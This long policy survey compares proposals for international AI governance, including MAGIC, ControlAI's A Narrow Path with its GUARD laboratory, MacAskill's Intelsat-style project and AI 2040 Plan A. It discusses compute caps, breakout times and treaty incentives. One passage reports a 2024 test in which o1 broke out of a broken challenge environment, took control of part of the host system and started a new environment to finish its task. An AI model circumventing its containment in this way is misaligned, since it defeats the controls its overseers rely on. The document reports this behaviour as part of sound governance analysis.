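MAGIC avoids that problem by letting the consortium exceed the compute cap, but this exemption seems to defeat the cap's purpose. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build systems above it safely, and an international body would not know either. A superintelligence that escaped from a treaty organisation in Singapore would be as dangerous as one that escaped from OpenAI, however good the organisation's security had been.

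The exemption is hard to justify wherever the limit is set. If crossing the limit is probably safe, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects and will resent the monopoly. If crossing it might be catastrophic, MAGIC should not cross it either. The exemption also makes the ban harder to defend in public, because people are more likely to accept that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build than that it is too dangerous for them but fine for someone else.

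One reply is the paper's rule that MAGIC must stop when safety has not been shown. MAGIC would first use its exemption at the level of GPT-4, a system many people were already using, and would need proof of safety before going further. Without rivals, it could wait for years. Under a strict reading of the rule, MAGIC would be close to a total ban, with a small group of scientists working on how the ban might safely end.

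The strength of this reply depends on whether MAGIC would have to prove a system safe before or after training it. If the proof had to come first, the exemption would do little harm, but the consortium might never get to use it. If MAGIC trained the system first and examined it afterwards, it would be doing what the MAGIC paper criticises in other proposals. Its remaining protection would be to abort training at the first warning sign, and the paper expresses doubt that such signs reliably appear in time. It quotes the head of Anthropic as saying that some of a model's abilities come to light only after a million people have used it, and a sealed laboratory would not have that many users.

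The reply has also weakened since 2023. A consortium founded on the same principle in late 2026 would begin with today's largest models, which may have taken about fifty times as much compute as GPT-4. Under the paper's rule, it would have to match their abilities with a provably safe design before attempting anything more advanced, and stop if it could not.

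## A Narrow Path's treaty system and its joint laboratory

Miotti wrote A Narrow Path with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, and ControlAI published it in October 2024. Under its plan, countries would have to pass domestic bans and license their own developers before the joint laboratory, GUARD, could open.

### Three phases and a 20-year delay

*A Narrow Path* has three phases, none of which aims to build superintelligence. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws and create regulators to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states and rogue AI development. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and developers use that knowledge to build "transformative AI", which could automate a great deal of work but would remain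 a tool under human control.

Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the long Future of Life Institute interview about the plan. ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to 15 years. The lower figure followed a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the higher one allowed for diminishing returns from larger training runs. Twenty years would outlast that range, but Miotti's reasons were more practical. Setting a definite number means having to check whether the measures would hold for that long, when it is easy to settle for ones that might help a little. Governments also need many years to set up institutions and fund a new science. Miotti thought they could finish sooner if they hurried, but did not want to plan on it.

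The 20-year period is a planning target, not a calculated estimate of how long the science would take. Miotti agreed with the interviewer that a fixed period mainly gives people something to rally around, since in principle the ban should last until the problems are solved.

In *The Narrow Path*, Wood (2024) published questions from a webinar on the plan. One listener, worried about the order of the phases, asked whether one or two states or people might already rule the world by the time anyone dealt with the concentration of power if governments tackled loss of control first. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that work on Phase 1 could begin before Phase 0 was complete, but that the pause had to come first.

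### What national regulators would forbid

Phase 0 depends on national law. Developers could not use AI to improve other AI, because a system that can improve itself can outgrow any other limit. To exclude ordinary software from the ban, A Narrow Path coined the term "found systems" for AI that is produced by mathematical optimisation, such as ChatGPT, rather than coded by people. The ban covers found systems that improve other found systems. Miotti's example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Nvidia could still use AI to design chips. An OpenAI researcher who asks a chatbot for some code is a borderline case, which Miotti would leave to companies' internal protocols and the courts.

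One commenter on *A Narrow Path* thought this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the definition leaves most software alone, but another commenter pointed out that it still covers nearly every useful AI system. The rule would be more disruptive now. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, a 2026 ControlAI post, that people use AI for most software development tasks, so Phase 0 would deprive AI developers of a tool they use every day.

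A Narrow Path would also bar developers from building AI that can break out of its environment. Miotti's example was a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers had given o1 a broken computer security challenge that could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of part of the surrounding system and started a new environment where it could finish the task. It got past one of the barriers around it but didn't leave the server.

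The strictest condition requires developers to know in advance what a system will not be able to do, as an engineer knows how much traffic a bridge can carry. This is easy for a program that looks for cancer in scans. The developer of a general system would have to show before release that it could not, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Miotti thinks this is possible in principle but said nobody has done it. Read strictly, the condition would keep every current frontier model off the market. However, Miotti stressed that ControlAI opposes only superintelligence, and he expected AI to transform work and education during the 20 years.

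Regulators would license powerful systems that met these conditions. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in a plan by Miotti. The plan is almost certainly A Narrow Path, because Miotti's 2023 treaty set much lower limits. Licensing or monitoring would begin with training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and with data centres that can perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which takes about a hundred H100 chips. Training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and data centres above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, would be illegal.

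A regulator could halt a training run, revoke a licence permanently, have a whole team fired or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Dissolution is harsher than an antitrust break-up, but it would be a penalty for breaking safety rules, not for being large.

### The Commission and GUARD

In Phase 1, a treaty would commit countries to these rules, and an inspectorate, the International AI Safety Commission, would check compliance. Miotti modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Commission would track the world's compute, much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. It would also confirm that each country had a working licensing system, and member states could monitor one another. Inspectors can find large data centres by their energy use. Later, chips might be able to confirm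 that a training run has a valid licence. Bengio is among those working on such chips, but Miotti did not want governments to wait for them.

An executive board modelled on the United Nations Security Council would make decisions. Major states and supranational organisations would be permanent members with vetoes, and a two-thirds majority of a wider council would elect the other members. When a webinar listener objected that vetoes could make wide compliance impossible, Whitfield answered that countries would agree much sooner to a treaty that kept vetoes. Whitfield proposed using that treaty to secure the pause, then negotiating a stronger one.

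GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do research too advanced for companies to do legally. It would work under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Once it had proved a result safe, it would share the result with the countries that signed the treaty.

Bilge had already designed a similar laboratory in an earlier treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Under that treaty, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and not even the laboratory could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The second limit is easy to state and fairly easy to check. The limit on GUARD that Miotti described in the interview is superintelligence itself, and Miotti conceded that nobody can yet say where superintelligence begins. Scientists are supposed to work that out in Phase 2, but GUARD would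 open in Phase 1, so it would be doing the riskiest research in the world before anyone could tell how close it was to superintelligence. The same objection applied to MAGIC's exemption, and a further year of work on the plan did not remove it.

Proving a result safe is just as hard. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody knows how to make evaluations, the usual tests of what a model can do, reliable and comprehensive. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. This matters less for narrow results, such as a protein structure or a mathematical proof, which GUARD could probably release without certifying the system that found them.

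### GUARD as a reason to join

Miotti gave GUARD two political purposes. It would offer countries that want more advanced AI an alternative to building it alone, which could lead them to develop superintelligence by accident or on purpose. It would also reward countries for signing the treaty. Miotti said that whoever controls transformative AI will have enormous economic and military power, and that a joint laboratory would commit its members in advance to sharing the benefits.

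The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked what this would mean for a country like Nigeria, which might expect to grow faster outside the treaty. Docker doubted that such a country would receive the benefits, because many discoveries can do harm as well as good. Miotti accepted that this was a problem. A much more powerful version of AlphaFold could help people design new pathogens, even if the system never acted on its own. GUARD might therefore release some results only through special channels, for example to the governments of member states.

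This weakens the incentive, because the discoveries a country most wants are often the ones others have most reason to withhold from it. Miotti did not say who would decide. Nigeria would be more likely to believe the promise if the treaty listed some benefits in advance, such as medicines or a fixed share of GUARD's income.

### How long a cheat would need

The limit on data centre size is based on breakout time, a concept from nuclear arms control. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. Miotti wanted an equivalent for AI that governments could calculate in advance. The AI version is the compute needed to train a forbidden system, divided by the data centre's usable speed.

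Under the limits listed above, the largest legal data centre performs at most 10¹⁹ operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. Even at top speed it would take more than three years. The licensing limits have the same ratio, so a data centre just too small to need a licence would also take about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

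In those eight years inspectors could notice the run and other countries could respond. A cheat could shorten the run by smuggling in chips, since doubling the chips halves the time. Ten data centres working on one model would need less than ten months if they lost no efficiency. Miotti answered that they would lose a lot, because data moves far more slowly over the internet than between neighbouring chips, and that countries should sanction anyone who tried. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training limits work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the limit stay harmless. Its suggested responses to improvements in distributed training include capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum permitted size, which would require more intrusive inspections.

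The limit on data centres is quite low, though Miotti called it "pretty high", and it would restrict companies much more than the limit on training runs. At 40% of top speed, a data centre at the limit would be only about one and a half times as fast as the chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. At the rate Lee calculated, the largest data centre of late 2025 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Governments would have to make its owner shrink it or divide it up. A company that obeyed the limit and used a single data centre would need four years to train another Grok 4, even though a run of that size is below the legal maximum for training runs.

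### When algorithms improve

The breakout time is eight years only while a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed and so shorten the breakout time.

| Compute that a dangerous system needs | Breakout time in one data centre at the limit |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 8 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 9½ months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 4 weeks |

The compute needed to train a dangerous system could fall quickly. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model seven years later costs $73, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations a model needs, so algorithms alone have improved more slowly. But if the compute for a dangerous system did fall at that rate, a secret government run that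 would take eight years with today's methods would take about 15 months if the government waited two years to start it. Including the wait, the run would finish in just over three years.

A commenter on *A Narrow Path* said the plan's main weakness is that monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from finding better algorithms. Miotti replied, in the Future of Life Institute interview, that compute is the best available proxy for capability but only a proxy, which is why the plan also bans self-improving AI and AI that can escape. Governments would also test AI systems against human remote workers on the same tasks, and a system that did better than the humans would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute had gone into it. Miotti gave a similar answer about systems that improve by using more compute at inference, which limits on training do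 not capture.

The test is a good idea for companies that cooperate. It would catch a capable model trained with too little compute to exceed a compute limit, and it measures something that matters outside the laboratory. But regulators could apply it only to existing systems they know about, so it would not lengthen the breakout time of a government working in secret. It also needs a clearer consequence for systems that do better than remote workers. If developers needed only a licence, companies could still sell such systems widely, while a ban would rule out much of the automation that Miotti expected during the 20 years.

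ControlAI now makes the same objection to a ban on new data centres in the United States. Leahy and Alfour say that existing data centres could run more and more powerful models as algorithms improve, possibly including superintelligence. The objection is weaker against the limits in A Narrow Path than against an American ban, because those limits would apply worldwide and come with other rules. But regulators would have to lower them before they knew about the latest improvement in algorithms.

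### How GUARD differs from MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues centred their MAGIC proposal on a consortium, with a ban on other developers to give it a monopoly. Without the consortium, the proposal would be just a moratorium. A Narrow Path instead makes prohibiting superintelligence its main goal. Countries would start on the prohibition before there was any laboratory, and GUARD, the joint laboratory, would come later, alongside the inspectors. If GUARD never opened, the bans, licences and inspections could continue, though countries would have less reason to join.

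GUARD would also let licensed companies use a thousand times as much training compute as MAGIC would have allowed, enough for a model like Claude Mythos. The limit on data centres would remove much of this freedom, but companies could at least keep selling and improving models like those of 2024.

MAGIC could eventually have built superintelligence if it had proved the system safe, whereas GUARD would stop at transformative AI. Miotti compared GUARD's likely products to AlphaFold. Stopping there makes GUARD easier to defend to people who think nobody should build superintelligence, but it doesn't resolve the worry that GUARD could exceed that limit without noticing.

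GUARD is still an exclusive project, because nobody else could lawfully do its most advanced work. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* described the plan as a Manhattan Project for AI with more concern for international stability and "a ban on competitors". The commenter also suggested that industry might accept GUARD more readily if it sold shares and subscriptions. But that would make GUARD a commercial monopoly on the world's best AI, with investors who wanted it to release products quickly.

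### A test against Chinese politics

In 2025, a participant in a policy sprint hosted by Apart Research and ControlAI examined how Phase 0 would fare in China. Bilge and Kasten, two of the plan's authors, commented on a draft of the analysis. The participant concluded that the plan assumes institutions China doesn't have, and identified four places where it could fail.

*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". In China, regulators are under pressure from the central government, local governments and companies. They might at first overlook a small under-reported training run and later shield a company advancing toward superintelligence. The participant pointed to failed attempts at independent regulation of the power sector in the early 2000s, and to current AI rules, which the authorities enforce in uneven campaigns. The proposed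 remedy is to ask for competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. China's nuclear regulators sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they work with IAEA inspectors, and most accounts describe the system as a success.

Local officials are another difficulty because they advance their careers through growth and investment, which gives them reason to protect a successful AI company in their region. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A treaty could give local authorities equipment and training, which would also let international staff see what was happening. It could also require more central control, though the participant recognised that this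 would conflict with independent regulation.

Companies might also cheat without any official's help. They could buy chips on the grey market, or train several models below the limit and merge them into a much more capable one after passing an audit. The participant thought weak internal oversight made such cheating more likely in China, and cited the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. The merging scenario is probably the weakest part of the critique, because merging separately trained models doesn't usually produce the capabilities of one large model. Training a single model across several data centres seems a more realistic way to cheat. Possible remedies include using chips that log a model's weights during training and having the Party committees already inside technology companies enforce the rules.

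The last failure could come years after China had signed. China has reason to comply while it depends on imported chips, but it will have less to lose by leaving the treaty once it can make enough advanced chips of its own. The United States is already in that position, so the argument applies to it at least as strongly. A Narrow Path deals with defection by states in Phase 1, and the participant wanted incentives against it from the start, including sanctions for leaving and access to advanced chips for staying. China could also get senior roles in GUARD and access to the best models that had passed safety tests, and all members could promise early on to share the profits of any safe and highly profitable AI.

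The critique rests on analogies, mostly from other industries, and some of them suggest solutions as well as problems. For example, central inspectors eventually obtained accurate figures from Hebei. The participant did not think an agreement with China was impossible, and suspected that the United States and the leading AI companies might currently be the greater obstacle. The critique is most persuasive about timing, because a country decides whether to sign before GUARD has produced anything to share.

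### From a joint laboratory to a ban

ControlAI has since moved away from that kind of incentive and no longer asks governments for a joint laboratory. Its Direct Institutional Plan does not mention GUARD, and Leahy and Alfour's proposal for a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence does not include a joint laboratory. Neither text rejects GUARD, so ControlAI may still support it as a later step.

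Under the newer proposal, the agreement would take effect only after enough countries had joined, so that no country risks signing alone. Members would verify one another's compliance, and penalties for violations would escalate. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size, and sanctions or trade embargoes on those that automate too much of their economies or let general-purpose AI into military command. They also say that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. Nigeria would be safer under such a treaty and would avoid sanctions by signing it, but it would not be promised a share of a joint laboratory's discoveries.

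## Joint projects led by allied or middle-power states

MAGIC and GUARD would have been open to every country. Other designs begin with a few states that already trust one another, which makes agreement easier but excludes most of the world, usually including China. The United States would lead three of these projects, each of which could become the only frontier developer. Two others would give Europe, or a wider group of middle powers, its own frontier laboratory without banning anyone else's.

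### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an exclusive project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The project would develop AGI, which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would then build superintelligence, which ControlAI wants to ban.

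Under MacAskill's proposal, nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chipmaking depends on these four, which could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines if the United States tried to build AGI alone. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out as a founder to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan is home to TSMC and would be among the strongest candidates by the same reasoning. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a reduced price in return for its factories.

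Members would invest money, receive a share of the profits and stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* limits outside training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Claude Mythos. A member could exceed this limit only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the new system could not automate much of AI research. The project's own training runs might be three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise have attempted. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop and start without being overtaken.

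The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its AI. Any company could also buy non-voting shares. A developer that won no contract could therefore profit as an investor, but it would be excluded from frontier work.

### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, explains why the country chose to work with partners. The American government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, and influence in developing countries. It promoted an international monopoly partly because it expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise own the system as a private monopoly and serve only rich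 countries.

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, and let the president appoint three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to form Intelsat. Members put in capital, earned a return on it and paid to use the satellites. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to do the engineering. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

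Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which Intelsat estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but for fourteen important kinds of decision it needed another 12.5% from its partners. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of these questions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay a decision but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

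The allies accepted these terms quickly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. It then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

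MacAskill prefers Intelsat to CERN as a model because he expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat sold a service and paid its investors, whereas CERN produces scientific knowledge. Intelsat's history also shows that the United States will sometimes accept limits on its control even when it could go ahead alone. The 2025 report did not call Intelsat clearly better than CERN, but a year later MacAskill described it as his preferred model.

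The comparison is weakest for military power. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat never required the United States to share anything as important as AGI might be. MacAskill's draft treaty also provides for renegotiation within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. When Intelsat's members renegotiated, the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them, but a country with AGI might need much less from its allies.

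### How the votes would fall

MacAskill's project would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. It would reserve 10% for all countries that follow its rules and sell the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company to hire, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

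To deploy a new model, the United States would need 66.7% of the vote, and it has 52%. If all eight other founders agree, the total is 67%, just enough. If one founder with an average share refuses, the total falls to about 65%, and the United States has to find the rest among the other shareholding countries. It can also block any major decision by itself, because all the other countries have only 48%.

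This assumes that every share carries a vote, but companies' shares do not. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, only 77% of the equity would vote, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of that, giving the United States the required two-thirds without any ally's support. The other founders' protection would then depend on the second condition, which requires five of the eight to agree. The main proposal includes that condition, but the draft treaty omits it. Under the treaty as written, the United States could gain sole control of every major decision if companies bought the spare shares instead of countries. Restoring the condition would fix this.

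MacAskill adds two technical checks. The leader of each founding country would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt its model weights so that unlocking them required at least two-thirds of the founders. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. If six of nine founders are needed, the key is the value at zero of a polynomial of degree five, and each founder holds one other point on its curve. Any six points are enough to calculate the key, but five are compatible with every possible key.

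The encryption would protect a stored model better than one in use, since chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. If the American government seized a working data centre, the allies would need their switches. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

### The offer to China

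MacAskill expects the United States to reject China as a founder, but he would encourage it to join later. A country that stays out and stops frontier training would be "in good standing". It would get restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also receive part of the reserved 10%. The project would divide half of that 10% equally between countries and the other half by population.

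If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the equity and Nigeria about 0.17%. If the project ever made a trillion dollars a year in profit, Nigeria would receive $1.7 billion, or roughly seven dollars per Nigerian, which is a small sum but a more definite promise than anything GUARD offered.

China would get little in return for ending frontier work at Moonshot and Z AI, though it could buy more shares. If China refused to stop training, the project would exclude it from AI-related trade, but this threat is weaker against a country whose own models are close to the frontier. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He replies that a UN-led project would be less feasible, make more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

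He also worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power. He has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it down, partly because he now thinks companies are more likely to make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. He still thinks a detailed plan is worth having ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

### Belfield's partnership with allies and companies

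Belfield proposes a similar coalition but expects the American government to make the decisions. It would inform and consult its allies but give them no votes. Their influence would come from being able to leave and take their money, chips or scientists with them. Belfield compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that the United States developed with its allies. One company led the work, with subcontractors from several partner countries, and partners that contributed more got earlier access and more of the technology. As Belfield notes, the aircraft also became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

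The partnership would grow in stages. Governments would first commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, then use them to train one frontier model as a pilot. They would pay for another generation only if the pilot went well. Users in the participating countries could use the model through a central service, or licensed companies and agencies could run their own copies under monitoring, much as nuclear power stations use fuel from a central enrichment plant.

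AI companies would be partners and continue to profit. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, since buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. In a later phase, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects without banning them. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a set period. A company that stayed out could train smaller models or build on the partnership's, but the arrangement would come close to a ban on developing frontier models independently.

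Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding races. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they compare only ways of building advanced AI, so they leave out the option of stopping.

The main objection is that the partnership could reduce perhaps four frontier developers to one, leaving less room for different approaches. Belfield replies that rising costs are already concentrating the industry, and that Congress and the courts would need strong powers to scrutinise the partnership. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that only four or five technology giants and their partners could work at the frontier, but by late 2026 there were about seven frontier developers, which weakens the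 claim that the industry is concentrating.

Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, and expects it to object, as it does to chip export controls. A state that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate, for example with sanctions or cyberattacks. Belfield thinks a joint project would alarm China less than a purely American one, because the United States would find it hard to persuade its allies and companies to join a secret attack. The project could also give China edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. However, the computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so China would be trusting allies who might not know everything. Belfield suggests that inspections like those in arms control could eventually provide better evidence.

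### Brundage's pooled civilian project

Brundage is more hopeful about including China and says less about who would make decisions. Members would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research, develop AI well beyond human abilities, and finally distribute its benefits, partly through weaker versions of the best system. Security comes first because a project that combined everyone's best methods before it could protect them would be an attractive target for theft.

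Existing companies would supply much of the compute, staff and knowledge. Brundage wants the project to complement these companies and leave to them the work they do better, such as designing chips. Rival companies would test one another's models for dangerous behaviour, which they rarely do now. They would probably need special permission under antitrust law to cooperate so closely. Brundage leaves open how they would share the resulting technology and the income from it.

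Companies could join gradually. One might commit 1% of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Brundage hopes that no single step would expose anyone to a major risk. The early steps would be small enough, but if the companies kept tripling their shares, each would have committed 27% by the fourth round, and the first would then have to commit 81% before knowing whether the second would follow. Later increases would have to be proportionally smaller. Brundage also suggests agreements that take effect only after enough others have signed, which would help with the same problem.

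A serious objection is that the project would speed up AI. Brundage expects faster progress in the third step, when members combine their compute and the methods they had kept from one another. The reply is that security and safety work would come first, and that a large lead would give the project time to slow down if it could not meet its safety standards. It could slow down only while it stayed ahead of everyone outside it. Brundage suspects that even a fairly reckless version of the third step might be safer than what will otherwise happen.

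China's decision whether to join is therefore crucial. Brundage wants the United States to lead and the other Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to join early, with every country taking part eventually. China might join if the security work were effective and transparent. If it stayed out, members would watch its progress through surveillance and espionage, as they do now. Brundage hopes members could stay ahead even if China matched them in compute, because the project would draw on researchers from around the world and let few of its discoveries out, but admits to not having solved the problem.

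### A European laboratory and a middle-power partnership

Neither of the two non-exclusive designs needs agreement from China or the United States. *CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory and estimates its three-year cost in 2024 prices.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips | €13 billion |
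| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| About 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operating costs | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

Each superchip contains two AI chips. If each chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, the laboratory would have about a million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That would make it a serious developer, but keeping up would be harder, because its whole budget would last less than a year at the rate Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

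Juijn and colleagues want the chips at no more than five sites, to avoid slowing large training runs. Most of the researchers would work in one place. Private companies could help pay for the laboratory and turn its research into products, after checks on their motives. American developers would lose customers but nothing else.

Abecassis and colleagues, who include Bengio and Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have researchers and some compute but cannot stay at the frontier alone. Several rich countries together seem able to afford one leading cluster and one training run, even at the prices Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. But a leading developer may need more than one of each in a year.

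The partnership would start with far less compute than the United States. In October 2025, the clusters that Abecassis and colleagues counted had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. Their proposal relies partly on five planned European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. They also hope that better research choices will make up for some of the missing compute, as they did for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

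The figures on researchers are more encouraging but less meaningful. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left for California years ago and may not want to return. Those who did return would build general models for the partnership. Companies in member countries would share the cost of this stage, the most expensive one, and then compete to adapt the models and sell products based on them.

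### Why another developer could add to the race

A new public laboratory would reduce market concentration by giving customers another seller. European governments would also have an alternative if an American company raised its prices or cut off access. Juijn and colleagues complain that between one and five companies and their cloud providers may decide the direction of AI. But the laboratory they propose would add a competitor, and they also blame competition between developers for carelessness about safety.

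A joint project would speed up the race most if it achieved its main goal of freeing its members from dependence on foreign models. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and is willing to use that time to test a dangerous model. If a European laboratory comes within two months of it, the company has only two months for testing before it risks losing first place. A laboratory two years behind would not put this pressure on the leader, but it would also leave Europe dependent on foreign models.

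Juijn and colleagues argue that the laboratory should fund between three and ten research programmes, including neglected approaches such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, instead of trying to beat American companies at what they already do. They add that other developers might have to follow if the laboratory set a high standard of transparency. Abecassis and colleagues likewise predict a "race-to-the-top", in which developers act more responsibly in order to attract scarce researchers, and point out that the partnership would not have to pursue short-term profit.

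Both effects are possible, particularly if one of the neglected approaches works. But a laboratory without shareholders could still be under pressure to move quickly. Governments that had spent €30 billion on catching up would want a competitive model, and Juijn and colleagues themselves warn against getting stuck in bureaucracy while the industry moves at "breakneck speed".

China would have little reason to oppose either project, since neither would restrict its developers. The United States could do more harm by withholding chips, most of which come from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues assume that sales will continue and say that ending dependence on American chips would require separate investment in chipmaking. Belfield and MacAskill suggest that allies who could credibly threaten to build their own frontier AI would have a better chance of being offered a real role in an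 American-led project. A laboratory founded to compete with existing developers might then become part of an exclusive project.

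## Safety advocates who prefer several developers, or a halt

Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence do not want a joint project, at least not yet. The AI Futures Project would keep several companies at the frontier and slow them down together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the 2000s, would stop every developer. Other campaigners would focus on inspectors instead of a joint laboratory. All of them accept the premise behind MAGIC and GUARD that a race to superintelligence will probably end badly.

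### Several companies under one ceiling

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 it published AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year account of what its six authors think governments should do instead. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, defended the plan at length in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

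The deal would forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training and selling models, but in data centres that both governments monitor. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on capability that the two countries would raise at the same time and rate. (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, worked on the plan but is not an official author.) In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause these increases at about the level of the best human experts. Companies would use AI at that level to work out how to make more capable AI safe. If that took longer than expected, the countries could extend the pause.

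Each government would regulate its own companies, and there would be no global regulator. Every training data centre would post logs of its activity online, so a company that had fallen behind could copy the leader's methods, which would keep the developers roughly level. Customers' conversations and the model weights would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) explains that open weights would help criminals and secret projects more than open research would, because removing the safety training from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new model from published code.

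Publication would end the United States' lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. In return, the deal would preserve the American lead in compute.

### Why the authors would not merge the companies

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly because competing developers have reason to neglect safety. Kokotajlo agrees that competition has this effect but thinks a monopoly would also be dangerous, because if AI eventually runs most of the economy and the armed forces, whoever gives it orders will have nearly all the power. In a single project, that could be one director or one president. Several developers with similar systems could check one another's power.

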